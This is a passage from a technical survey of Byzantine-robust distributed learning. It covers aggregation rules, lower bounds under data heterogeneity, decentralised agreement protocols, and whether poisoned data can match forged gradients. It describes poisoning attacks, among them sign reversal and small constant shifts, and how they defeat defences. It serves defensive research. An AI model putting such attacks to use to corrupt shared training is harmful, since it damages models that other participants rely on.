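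The second filter limits how often the server accepts gradients from one worker. Without it, a Byzantine worker that answers faster than the others could supply every update. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that no method can tolerate even one Byzantine worker if there is no limit on delays or on how many consecutive gradients the server accepts from one worker. The server therefore rejects a new gradient if any $f$ workers would account for more than $f$ of the $2f+1$ gradients made up of the new one and the last $2f$ accepted. At least $f+1$ of any $2f+1$ consecutive accepted gradients then come from honest workers.

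Under this rule, each worker can appear only once among the $2f+1$ gradients, because a worker that appeared twice would, together with $f-1$ others, account for at least $f+1$ of them. With $f=3$, a worker has to wait until the server has accepted gradients from six others. If there are 10 workers and the three Byzantine ones stay silent, the seven honest workers must take strict turns at the pace of the slowest, which is the waiting that asynchronous training is meant to avoid. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can lead to a shuffled rota, and they leave open whether it is too harsh. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) handles the same problem by assuming that less than half of the updates are Byzantine. It limits the Byzantine share of updates rather than of workers because fast workers send more updates than slow ones.

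Finally, the server multiplies each accepted gradient by a weight that falls with its staleness $\tau$. The weight $e^{-0.2\tau}$ scales a gradient that is 12 updates old to 9% of its original size, and one that is 24 updates old to less than 1%. Damaskinos and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with gradients averaging 12 updates old. Training diverged without weights, and $e^{-0.2\tau}$ worked better than the weight $1/(1+\tau)$ from an earlier method. When gradients were much older, $1/(1+\tau)$ did better because the exponential weights were almost zero.

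### What Kardam guarantees and what it costs

Kardam's theorem requires $n>3f+1$, so just under a third of the workers can be Byzantine. The tests used 10 workers with $f=3$, one fewer than the theorem requires. As with Krum, the accepted gradients point roughly in the right direction on average only while the true gradient is larger than the noise. Damaskinos and colleagues define resilience as convergence of the gradient to zero, but their bound on its average squared length includes a noise variance term that does not shrink with longer training.

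The first filter discards gradients even when every worker is honest. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that the useful share lies between

$$\frac{n-2f}{n-f}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n-f}{n}.$$

With 10 workers and $f=3$, the upper limit is 70%, which applies when there are no attackers, and the lower limit is 57%. Byzantine workers can push the share down to the lower limit by sending gradients that barely change. These gradients pass the filter without improving the model, and the filter then discards the gradients of three of the seven honest workers. This attack wastes 43% of the honest gradients, although the paper's abstract gives the slowdown as less than $f/n$, which is 30% here. In tests without attackers, the server dropped 27.9% or 19.6% of the gradients, depending on the weights.

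Kardam blocked every forged gradient when three of 10 workers sent the true gradient multiplied by −10. But *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) later reported that Kardam failed under two attacks that required no knowledge of the honest gradients. In one of them, it filtered out about the same proportion of honest gradients as of Byzantine ones. This may be because the ratio Kardam checks depends more on the noise in the gradients than on the shape of the loss when the model takes small steps. *Zeno++* (2019) notes that Kardam is also vulnerable to an attacker who can send gradients under other workers' names, because it keeps a record for each worker.

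### Several servers, some of them Byzantine

Kardam still needs an honest server. Damaskinos and colleagues note that state machine replication of the server could provide one. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, consider this impractical, since the servers would have to agree on every update while exchanging vectors of several hundred megabytes. In an asynchronous network, exact agreement is not even possible in general. Their method, ByzSGD, instead lets honest servers hold slightly different models:

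1. Every server sends its model to every worker. Each worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the first models it receives, computes a gradient there, and sends it to every server.
2. Each server combines the first gradients it receives by subset search, here called minimum-diameter averaging, and updates its own model.
3. Every $T$ rounds (333 in the experiments), the servers also send their models to one another. Each server replaces its own model with the coordinate-wise median of the first models it receives.

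A machine that expects $n$ messages can wait for only $n-f$ of them, because the $f$ Byzantine senders may stay silent. But the $f$ missing senders may instead be honest but slow, in which case $f$ of the messages received are Byzantine. Honest messages outnumber these only if $n-f\ge2f+1$, which means $n\ge3f+1$. ByzSGD requires $n\ge3f+1$ for workers and $n\ge3f+2$ for servers, so tolerating one Byzantine worker and one Byzantine server takes at least four workers and five servers.

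Honest servers' models diverge because each server uses whichever gradients arrive first. Byzantine workers can also send a different gradient to each server. If the servers never compared models, these differences would add up until one server's gradients were useless to another.

The median in step 3 does not always stop the drift. Suppose there are five servers, one of them Byzantine, and each waits for four models, including its own. For one parameter, two honest servers have the value 0 and two have the value 4. The Byzantine server sends −100 to the first pair and 100 to the second, and one honest model reaches each server too late. The first pair may then take the median of −100, 0, 0 and 4, which is 0, while the second pair takes the median of 0, 4, 4 and 100, which is 4. The gap has not shrunk, though it cannot grow either, because the median always stays within the range of honest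 values. If the four honest models had arrived first, every server would have computed 2 and the gap would have closed at once.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every possible combination of honest messages has some chance of arriving first. The gap between the servers' models then shrinks by a constant factor, on average, with each exchange. The learning rate also falls toward zero, so the servers drift apart less between exchanges and their models eventually become equal.

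The theorem's conclusion is that the gradient tends to zero at every honest server. But it assumes that the gradient's norm always stays above a fixed bound, part of which is proportional to the number of parameters. The assumption and the conclusion can't both hold, so the result is better read as a guarantee of progress until the norm reaches that bound, which may be very large for a neural network.

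### The overhead of ByzSGD

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested ByzSGD with up to 20 workers and 6 servers. Without attackers, ordinary TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 268 seconds. The slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer, and its final accuracy was about 5% lower. The overhead in updates per second ranged from 28% to 220% across different networks.

In a synchronous network, each worker can fetch one model instead of several and check it with two filters. One is similar to Kardam's first filter, and the other limits how far a model may move between rounds. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) describes one such system, LIUBEI. Making this change to ByzSGD increased updates per second by up to 70% and reduced the required number of workers to $2f+1$, but did not reduce the required number of servers.

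The small constant shift from *A Little Is Enough* still cut accuracy from 67% to about 40% when eight workers were Byzantine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues attribute this to honest gradients that were noisier than their theorem allows. ByzSGD coped well with one Byzantine server that reversed its model, sent random numbers, set a tenth of the weights to zero, or multiplied every weight by 1.035. But none of these attacks is designed to keep honest servers apart, as the Byzantine server in the example does.

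### Averaging agreement

ByzSGD still separates servers from workers and assumes that all honest workers draw from the same data. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) drop both conditions in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*. Each of $n$ nodes has its own data and model, and none has a special role. The adversary can delay messages for any finite time, and the proof no longer relies on favourable combinations of messages.

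They reduce the learning problem to a simpler one about vectors. Let each of the $h=n-f$ honest nodes start with a vector $x_j$, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the largest distance between two of these vectors. A deterministic algorithm achieves *$C$-averaging agreement* if, for any chosen $N$ and any attack, the honest nodes end with vectors $y_j$ such that

$$\Delta(y)\le\frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert\bar y-\bar x\rVert\le C\,\Delta(x),$$

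where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the honest averages. The nodes can thus get as close to one another as they like, while their average moves by a limited amount. For randomised algorithms, the conditions apply to expected squared distances.

This is weaker than approximate agreement, an older problem in which every output must also lie in the smallest convex region containing the honest inputs. With $d$ parameters, the known method for approximate agreement needs more than $(d+2)f$ nodes, so training a model with a million parameters would require more than a million nodes to tolerate one Byzantine node.

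An algorithm achieves *$C$-collaborative learning* if, for any $\delta>0$, the honest nodes' models end within about $\delta$ of one another and the gradient of the honest nodes' average loss at their average model has length at most about $(1+\delta)CK$. Here $K$ is the largest difference between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same parameters, so the guarantee weakens as the nodes' data differ more.

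El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent when $K>0$. To turn averaging agreement into learning, all honest nodes start with the same model. In round $t$, each node:

1. computes a gradient at its own model;
2. runs averaging agreement on the gradients with $N=\lceil\log_2 t\rceil$, which divides their diameter by at least $t$;
3. takes a step using the resulting gradient;
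4. runs averaging agreement on the models with $N=1$, which halves their diameter.

The last step keeps the models close together, so the nodes compute their gradients at almost the same point. The average of the models then follows ordinary gradient descent, except that the agreement step may shift the average gradient by up to $C$ times the diameter of the honest gradients. The nodes use larger samples as training goes on, so noise becomes negligible and the diameter falls to about $K$. Training can therefore make progress until the gradient's norm is about $CK$. The number of rounds is of order $1/\delta^3$, so halving $\delta$ requires about eight times as many rounds.

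The other direction turns learning into averaging agreement. Give node $j$ the loss $\lVert\theta-x_j\rVert^2$, whose gradient is $2(\theta-x_j)$. Two nodes' gradients differ by $2\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert$ everywhere, so $K=2\Delta(x)$. The average loss has the gradient $2(\bar\theta-\bar x)$ at the average model $\bar\theta$, and the learning guarantee limits its length to $(1+\delta)CK$. Dividing by two gives

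$$\lVert\bar\theta-\bar x\rVert\le(1+\delta)\,C\,\Delta(x).$$

Any limit on averaging agreement therefore also limits learning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that asynchronous averaging agreement is impossible for $n\le3f$, and that $C$ cannot be below $2f/h$ even if every node waits for $h$ messages.

### Two algorithms for averaging agreement

One algorithm repeats the minimum-diameter averaging of ByzSGD over several rounds of messages. It requires $n\ge6f+1$, partly because a Byzantine node can send each recipient a different vector. The other algorithm prevents this with reliable broadcast, in which nodes relay messages so that all of them accept the same vector from each sender. The relays also ensure that any two honest nodes have at least $n-f$ vectors in common. Each node then takes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and repeats the process. This algorithm requires only $n\ge3f+1$,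 the fewest nodes possible. In a synchronous network, the two algorithms require $n\ge4f+1$ and $n\ge2f+1$, respectively.

The constant $C$ measures accuracy, and lower is better. The formulas of El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the following values when each node waits for $n-f$ messages:

| Nodes | Byzantine | Lower limit | Minimum-diameter averaging | Trimmed mean with reliable broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
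| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.86 | no guarantee | 14.3 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.36 | 5.3 | 2.4 |

Minimum-diameter averaging is much more accurate when Byzantine nodes are rare, and its constant approaches 1.5 times the lower limit as the network grows. But in the last row, where it has barely enough nodes, its guarantee is worse than the trimmed mean's. It also must search through subsets, which takes exponential time if the proportion of Byzantine nodes is constant. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a faster version in which each node discards the $f$ vectors farthest from its own, but this version needs $7f+1$ nodes.

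Their experiments measured overhead rather than resistance to attack, with $f=1$ and at most 10 nodes. Minimum-diameter averaging was at most 1.7 times slower than plain averaging between all nodes when the nodes had similar data, and the slowdown nearly tripled when their data differed. The trimmed mean was more than ten times slower because reliable broadcast sends so many messages.

### From ten participants to a million

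The choice of average matters more without a server, because a rule that works for one server may never bring several nodes together. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the geometric median. Suppose each node takes the geometric median of the minimum-diameter subset instead of the subset's average. If half the honest nodes start at one point and half at another, Byzantine nodes can send each half extra copies of its own point. Each half may then stay at its point, and the attack can repeat forever.

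Cambus and colleagues propose a method in which each node builds two boxes and moves to the middle of their overlap. For the first box, the node removes enough extreme values on each coordinate to leave a range within that of the honest values. The second box encloses the geometric medians of all subsets of $n-f$ vectors. If fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine and the network is synchronous, the longest side of the box around the honest vectors shrinks by at least half in each round.

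The result's distance from the honest geometric median is at most $2\sqrt d$ times the radius of the smallest ball containing all the medians that could be the honest one. With a million parameters, the factor is 2,000, so the guarantee is weak for large models. Cambus and colleagues also prove that Krum has no finite factor, but this is partly because of how they measure error. If exactly $n-f$ vectors arrive and all are honest, only one median is possible, so the radius is zero and the factor is infinite for any other output.

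They tested the method with 10 clients, one or two of them Byzantine. When one client was Byzantine and the clients' data differed, they report over 78% accuracy in every setting. The number of subsets would be a serious obstacle in a larger network, since it rises from 45 for 10 clients with two Byzantine ones to over $10^{20}$ for 100 clients with 20 Byzantine ones.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) addresses scale, with experiments involving up to a million participants. Its protocol finds an approximate coordinate-wise median by counting. For each parameter, every participant submits 1 if their own value is no higher than a public number, and 0 otherwise. If fewer than half submit 1, the median is above that number, so the next public number is higher. Each count halves the remaining range, so finding a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes 11 counts. The search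 runs on all parameters at once.

To keep the answers private, each participant splits its answer into random-looking shares and distributes them among a small committee. The committee can add up the answers without seeing any of them, and it checks that each one is 0 or 1, so a Byzantine participant that lies changes a count by at most one. The committees form a tree and pass their totals upward. The top committee adds random noise before releasing the count, so that the result reveals little about any individual.

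Giskard scales because of its tree. Each participant's traffic grows only with a power of the logarithm of $n$, while in the closest competing protocols the busiest participants' traffic grows at least in proportion to $n$. Touat and colleagues report a reduction in traffic of almost three orders of magnitude. Every participant also receives the same median from the top committee, so honest participants' models do not drift apart.

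Ignoring rounding and the privacy noise, the squared error is at most

$$\frac{2(n-f)}{\lceil n/2\rceil-f}$$

times the honest variance, which is about 5.3 times when a fifth of the participants are Byzantine. The median itself could tolerate almost half, but Giskard tolerates less than a quarter because every committee needs a large honest majority.

Giskard achieves this scale by going back to a common clock, requiring every message from an honest participant to arrive within a known time. It also assumes that the adversary chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol starts. The committees stay the same throughout training, so an adversary that could wait until they had formed could control every count by corrupting only the few dozen or few hundred members of the top committee.

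## Honest participants whose data differ

Momentum cannot remove the differences between honest workers' data, known as heterogeneity. An honest worker with unusual data can send exactly what a Byzantine worker would send, so no aggregation rule can tell the two apart.

Suppose ten workers each send one number and $f=2$. Eight send 0 and two send 1. If the two who sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest average is 0. If two of those who sent 0 are Byzantine, the honest workers sent six zeros and two ones, and their average is 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must return the same answer.

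The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ limits the squared error to $\kappa$ times the honest variance. In the first case all honest values agree, so their variance is zero and the rule must output exactly 0. It then also outputs 0 in the second case, where that answer is wrong by 0.25. The squared error there is 0.0625 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so $\kappa$ is at least one third.

The same calculation works for any $n$ and $f$. With $n-f$ zeros and $f$ ones, the honest average in the second case is $f/(n-f)$ and the honest variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. Therefore

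$$\kappa\;\ge\;\frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2}=\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

This is how Allouah and colleagues prove that the floor applies to every aggregation rule. The floor is 0.01 with one Byzantine worker in 100, 0.125 with ten, 0.75 with 30 and 4.5 with 45.

The server could also output 0.125, which is wrong by the same amount in both cases and halves the largest possible error. But the rule would then make an error even when all the honest workers agree, so no finite $\kappa$ would describe it.

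### The error that remains after training

The same ten workers can train a model with one parameter $\theta$. Let each worker's loss be half the squared distance between $\theta$ and its own number, so that its gradient is either $\theta$ or $\theta-1$. The workers compute these gradients exactly. The best model is 0 or 0.25, depending on who is lying, so any model is at least 0.125 from the best one in at least one of the two cases. More rounds don't help because no one can tell from the messages which case is true.

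Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of the honest workers' true gradients, valid at every setting of the parameters. Allouah and colleagues generalise the example to show that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient length below

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2.$$

The factor of one quarter comes from the compromise, since half the distance means a quarter of the squared distance.

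They also prove an upper limit. If the workers send exact gradients and the server uses a rule with coefficient $\kappa$, the squared gradient length falls to at most $4\kappa G^2$ after enough rounds. With two Byzantine workers out of ten, the lower limit is $0.08\,G^2$, while the upper limit is $1.3\,G^2$ for a rule with the smallest possible $\kappa$, $10.7\,G^2$ for the trimmed mean and $32\,G^2$ for Krum. Krum's guarantee is very weak when the honest workers' data differ a lot. All of these errors vanish if the data are alike, because $G$ is then zero.

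### A breakdown point below one half

Even some very simple tasks have no fixed limit $G^2$. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity*. Two honest workers fit a line of slope $\theta$ through the origin. One holds the point (1, 0) and has the gradient $\theta$. The other holds the point (0, 1), where the line predicts 0 whatever its slope, so this worker's gradient is always 0. The variance of the two gradients is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit.

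They therefore let the disagreement grow with the average honest gradient $\nabla L_H$:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest workers and $L_i$ is the loss of worker $i$. In the example, the average gradient is $\theta/2$, so $G=0$ and $B=1$ are enough. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains at the best model, and $B$ limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from it.

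With this condition, an algorithm can give a useful guarantee only if

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Below this breakdown point, some bowl-shaped loss with curvature at least $\mu$ still leaves the algorithm with an excess loss of at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

The table gives the second fraction for several values of $B^2$:

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | 1% Byzantine | 10% Byzantine | 20% Byzantine |
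|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.010 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.010 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.011 | 0.20 | unlimited |
| 8 | 10% | 0.011 | unlimited | unlimited |

The breakdown point is lower because some honest workers' losses may barely differ between models. Suppose that six of ten workers have almost flat losses minimized at 0, two have steep losses also minimized at 0, and two have equally steep losses minimized at $z$. The best model is 0 if the pair at $z$ is lying, but almost $z$ if the steep pair at 0 is lying, because the six flat losses have little effect on the average. In the second case, the average honest gradient is about a quarter of a steep worker's gradient, and the variance is about three times the square of that average. So $B^2=3$, for which the formula gives a breakdown point of exactly two in ten. The flatter the six losses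 are, the farther away $z$ can be, so the error has no upper limit.

$B$ can be large. For convex losses, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues show that $B^2$ need not exceed $2L_{\max}/\mu-1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss. If $L_{\max}=100\mu$, this bound is 199, which would put the breakdown point at about one worker in 200. The true breakdown point may be much higher, since $B$ may be much smaller than the bound allows.

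In their test on MNIST, each of ten honest workers held images of a single digit, and up to nine Byzantine workers sent gradients with the sign reversed. They tried four rules (Krum, the median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean), each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing. All four failed when there were four or more Byzantine workers, which is more than a quarter of the total. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$. But they could only roughly estimate $G$ and $B$ for this task, and another rule might not have failed, so the test is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm it.

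For a rule with coefficient $\kappa$, the squared gradient length falls, on average over the rounds, to at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},\qquad\text{provided that }\kappa B^2<1.$$

A rule whose coefficient is at the floor would satisfy this condition all the way up to the breakdown point, but the coefficients proved for known rules are larger. With $B^2=2$, a rule at three times the floor has a guarantee only up to 12.5% Byzantine workers, instead of 25%. The bound on the number of training rounds also grows as $1-\kappa B^2$ shrinks, and it doubles when $\kappa B^2$ is one half. Nobody knows whether a better algorithm could avoid this slowdown.

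### Mixing with nearest neighbours

Krum and the median can make a large error even when Byzantine workers are rare. Suppose that four honest workers send −1, four send 1, and a single Byzantine worker also sends 1. The honest average is 0, but both rules output 1 because five of the nine values are 1. The squared error equals the honest variance, so $\kappa$ is at least 1 for both rules, whereas the lower bound on $\kappa$ for any rule with one Byzantine worker in nine is only $1/7$. Adding equal numbers of honest workers at −1 and 1 would not help, because the Byzantine worker would still give 1 a majority.

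Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed in *Fixing by Mixing*, reduces this error. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest vectors, including itself. In the example, each −1 becomes the average of four −1s and four 1s, which is 0. Each 1 becomes the average of five 1s and three −1s, which is 0.25. Krum and the median then output 0.25 instead of 1.

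Mixing works because each group of neighbours contains $n-f$ vectors, as many as there are honest workers, so it can differ from the honest set in at most $f$ members. When $f$ is small, all the averages are therefore close to the honest average and to one another. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing turns a coefficient $\kappa$ into one of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

With one Byzantine worker in 100, mixing lowers the proved coefficient for Krum from 6.06 to 0.57. With ten, it raises the coefficient slightly, from 6.75 to 6.89. The proof therefore shows a large benefit only when Byzantine workers are rare. Mixing takes about as much computation as Krum.

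Mixing cannot reduce the error below the lower bound. If eight workers send 0 and two send 1, mixing leaves the zeros unchanged and turns each 1 into 0.25. Krum and the median still output 0, which is off by 0.25 if the two workers that sent 1 are honest and two of those that sent 0 are Byzantine.

### Why bucketing is less reliable

In bucketing, an earlier method by Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the vectors, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. On average over the shuffles, this brings the honest inputs closer together.

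Allouah and colleagues, whose own method competes with bucketing, point out two weaknesses. An unlucky shuffle may put similar vectors in the same bucket, and the averages then differ as much as the original vectors did. Byzantine workers may also land in separate buckets and corrupt one average each. With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, and buckets of two, this happens in eight of nine shuffles and raises the corrupt share from 20% of the workers to 40% of the averages. To keep a majority of the averages honest in the worst case, the bucket size $s$ can be at most about $n/(2f)$, so bucketing offers no benefit when nearly half the workers are Byzantine.

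### Tests of mixing and bucketing

Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. They gave the honest workers very different mixtures of digits and used momentum with $\beta=0.9$. The Byzantine workers tried five attacks: the small constant shift, inner-product manipulation, reversed signs, wrong labels, and mimicry, in which they all copy one honest worker. The table shows each rule's accuracy under the attack that harmed it most:

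| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Averaging with no attackers reached 98.0%, so even the best combination lost 19 points. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so the final models may have been worse. The median and the trimmed mean give the same result with bucketing because 17 workers form nine buckets, and trimming four bucket averages from each end leaves only the middle one.

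Mixing was not the best choice against every attack. Under the small constant shift, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. When the attack reversed signs, it reached 91.3% with bucketing and 86.3% with mixing. But no attack was disastrous with mixing, which matters because the attacker chooses the attack after seeing the defence.

On CIFAR-10, 2 of 17 workers were Byzantine and the honest workers' data differed moderately. Under the small constant shift attack, bucketing with the median or the geometric median ended near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, while mixing did far better. All the methods learned well when the attack used wrong labels instead.

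The theory does not fully explain these results. For Krum with 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, mixing raises the proved coefficient from 8.7 to 23.8, although accuracy improved greatly. The trimmed mean already has a coefficient of the best possible order, yet mixing nearly tripled its lowest accuracy. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analyzing typical inputs instead of the worst ones might explain the difference.

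### Tight bounds and inexact gradients

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend the analysis to workers that compute noisy gradients on random samples. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the error that remains after long training is, up to constants,

$$\frac{\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ without momentum,}\qquad \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{ with momentum at the workers.}$$

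For example, if $\kappa=0.25$, $B^2=2$ and $\sigma^2=4G^2$, the remaining error is $2.5\,G^2$ without momentum and $0.5\,G^2$ with it. Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so a better proof could not in general remove the noise term for the method without momentum or the heterogeneity term for either method. Their bounds apply to rules with a given $\kappa$, while those of Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues apply to any algorithm.

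Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, reach the heterogeneity term by a shorter route. Combining the definition of $\kappa$ with the limit on disagreement shows that the server's output $R$ satisfies

$$\lVert R-\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2\le\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The server therefore has a gradient with an absolute error of $\kappa G^2$ and a relative error of $\kappa B^2$. Mathematicians have long studied gradient descent with such errors, and their results apply whether the errors come from rounding or from an adversary. One of these results gives the best possible final error, up to a constant, for bowl-shaped losses. So when honest gradients are exact, the server can do almost as well without a record of which worker sent which gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that it needs this record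 when the gradients are noisy.

This approach also puts a price on speed. Let $c=L/\mu$ be the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature of the average honest loss. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to $c$, while accelerated methods need only about $\sqrt c$. In return, accelerated methods require a smaller relative error. The best earlier analyses of this kind of error allowed about $1/c$, and Gaucher and colleagues raise this to $1/\sqrt c$. In the worst case for $B$, and ignoring constants, $c=100$ gives:

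| Method | Rounds proportional to | Byzantine share tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 100 | 1% |
| Earlier accelerated methods | 10 | 0.01% |
| Method of Gaucher and colleagues | 10 | 0.1% |

A rule related to centred clipping has a coefficient of at most $2f/(n-3f)$. With ten Byzantine workers out of 100, this bound is 0.29, compared with 0.84 for the trimmed mean and a floor of 0.125.

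### Shared representations with personal parts

The lower bounds assume that all participants must use the same model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It splits each participant's model into a representation, which turns an input into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into a prediction. Participants share the representation, but each has its own head. A children's hospital and a hospital for the elderly could then extract the same features from a scan but weight them differently.

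In each round, every participant:

1. fits its own head to a batch of its data, using the current representation;
2. computes a gradient for the representation on a second batch;
3. adds this gradient to its momentum and sends the result to the server, which combines the vectors with a robust rule.

Once the heads account for the differences between participants, the honest gradients for the representation disagree only because the representation is still imperfect and the data are limited. The error bound has no lasting term for heterogeneity. One of its remaining terms is proportional to $\kappa d_{\text{head}}/\tau$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of a head and $\tau$ is the number of examples in a batch. Using more examples shrinks this term, whereas more data would not reduce $G^2$.

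This is consistent with the impossibility results because the server no longer has to find one answer for everyone. If each of the ten workers from the first example keeps its own number in its model's head, the server doesn't have to choose between 0 and 1. But the theorem assumes that one representation suits every honest participant. If a few hospitals need features that the others don't, the disagreement returns in the shared representation. The theorem also assumes that each head fits its batch exactly, that every round brings new data, and that the loss is well-behaved near the true representation.

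### The impossible-safety argument

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), El Mhamdi and colleagues use limits of this kind to argue that strong safety guarantees are unattainable for models with very many parameters that learn from very diverse users. The bounds above support the point about diversity, because collecting more data from the same users does not reduce $G$. The number of parameters matters because $G^2$ sums the squared disagreement over all of them. If honest gradients typically differ from their average by 0.001 on each parameter, $G^2$ is 1 for a million parameters and 1,000 for a billion.

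Current language models clearly have enough parameters to satisfy this premise, but the conclusion about dimension does not always follow. Gaucher and colleagues note that some rules have an error that does not depend on dimension. These rules measure how much honest vectors vary in the worst direction rather than in total over all directions. But practical versions of such defences can still have the $\sqrt d$ bias described in the section on Bulyan.

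More parameters can also reduce disagreement. Ruan and colleagues point out that an over-parameterised model may fit every honest participant's data at once. All honest gradients are then zero at the same point, so $G$ can be zero even though the data differ. But no model can fit the data of two honest participants who give opposite answers to the same question, unless the input indicates whose answer to give. A language model's prompt often contains such clues, so assuming a single answer for everyone is less realistic there than in the ten-worker example.

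The assumption that users are diverse and unverified fits a model trained on public web text. The relevant participants are the people who wrote the text, not the developer's machines, which may all receive similar random samples. One person can publish under many names, so nobody knows how large $f$ is. The assumption fits less well when a developer buys data from known suppliers or commissions it from its own staff.

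Trusted data weaken the argument further, because here too a small amount can show which of the two situations holds. Ruan and colleagues object that a server often has no such data. A company that trains a language model can usually produce some, but those data settle only the questions they cover.

With 1% Byzantine participants and $B^2=2$, the fraction in the lower bound is only about 0.01, so the bound rules out a perfect guarantee but still allows a useful one. The bound also concerns the average loss of honest participants rather than safety, and a model can have a slightly higher loss than necessary without ever giving dangerous advice. The argument is therefore convincing against the claim that a model trained on open data can be both arbitrarily accurate and secure, but it does not prove that every large model is unsafe.

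### Whether removing outliers silences minorities

A rule that discounts unusual vectors may exclude honest participants whose data are unusual. In the ten-worker example, if the two workers who sent 1 are honest, they are a quarter of the honest participants, yet an output of 0 gives them no influence.

The robustness coefficient compares the output only with the honest average, so it does not measure how the harm is distributed among honest participants. With the losses used above, moving the model from 0.25 to 0 raises the average honest loss by only 0.03, but it raises the loss of each of the two participants by 0.22 and lowers the loss of each of the other six by 0.03. A hospital with rare patients could thus receive a much worse model while the average accuracy barely changed. Tests by Karimireddy and colleagues on unbalanced digit data showed that this effect does not require an attacker.

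The floor makes some loss of minority influence unavoidable, but Krum and the median can cause far more than it requires. Plain averaging does not protect minorities either, since one Byzantine participant can then ruin the model for everyone, but this common defence does not justify the extra loss. Mixing reduces that loss, and personal heads let a minority keep part of the model for itself.

A minority's influence also depends on the $f$ that the server assumes. For eight zeros and two ones, the trimmed mean is 0.2 with $f=0$, 0.125 with $f=1$ and 0 with $f=2$. A group of at most $f$ participants who share the same extreme value can have no effect on the result. If the organisers verify who the participants are and can justify a smaller $f$, the server can give small groups more weight without added risk.

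## Whether poisoned data can do what forged gradients do

The smallest $f$ the organisers can justify depends on how hard it is for an attacker to control a participant. To send a forged gradient from a phone, the attacker must break into the phone and replace its training software. Poisoning the data is much easier, because the attacker only has to type, upload or label bad data, and the phone's own software then computes a correct gradient on it. The guarantees in the earlier sections cover forged gradients. If few real attackers can forge gradients and bad data do little harm, much of that protection is unnecessary.

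### The objection from deployed systems

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that papers on attacks and defences commonly gave the adversary an unrealistically large share of the participants, 20% to 50%. Google's phone keyboard, which learns to predict words by federated learning, has about a billion installations, so 25% of them would be 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy phones at about \$25 each and take them over, or run a network of hacked phones that malware scanners miss, and then pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. An attacker with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords.

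Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore assume that at most 0.01% of participants send forged updates and at most 0.1% train on poisoned data. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts rather than from counts of real attacks. They tested both attacks against a server that takes the plain average, using handwritten characters (FEMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase):

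| Data | Participants | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% | Forged updates, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
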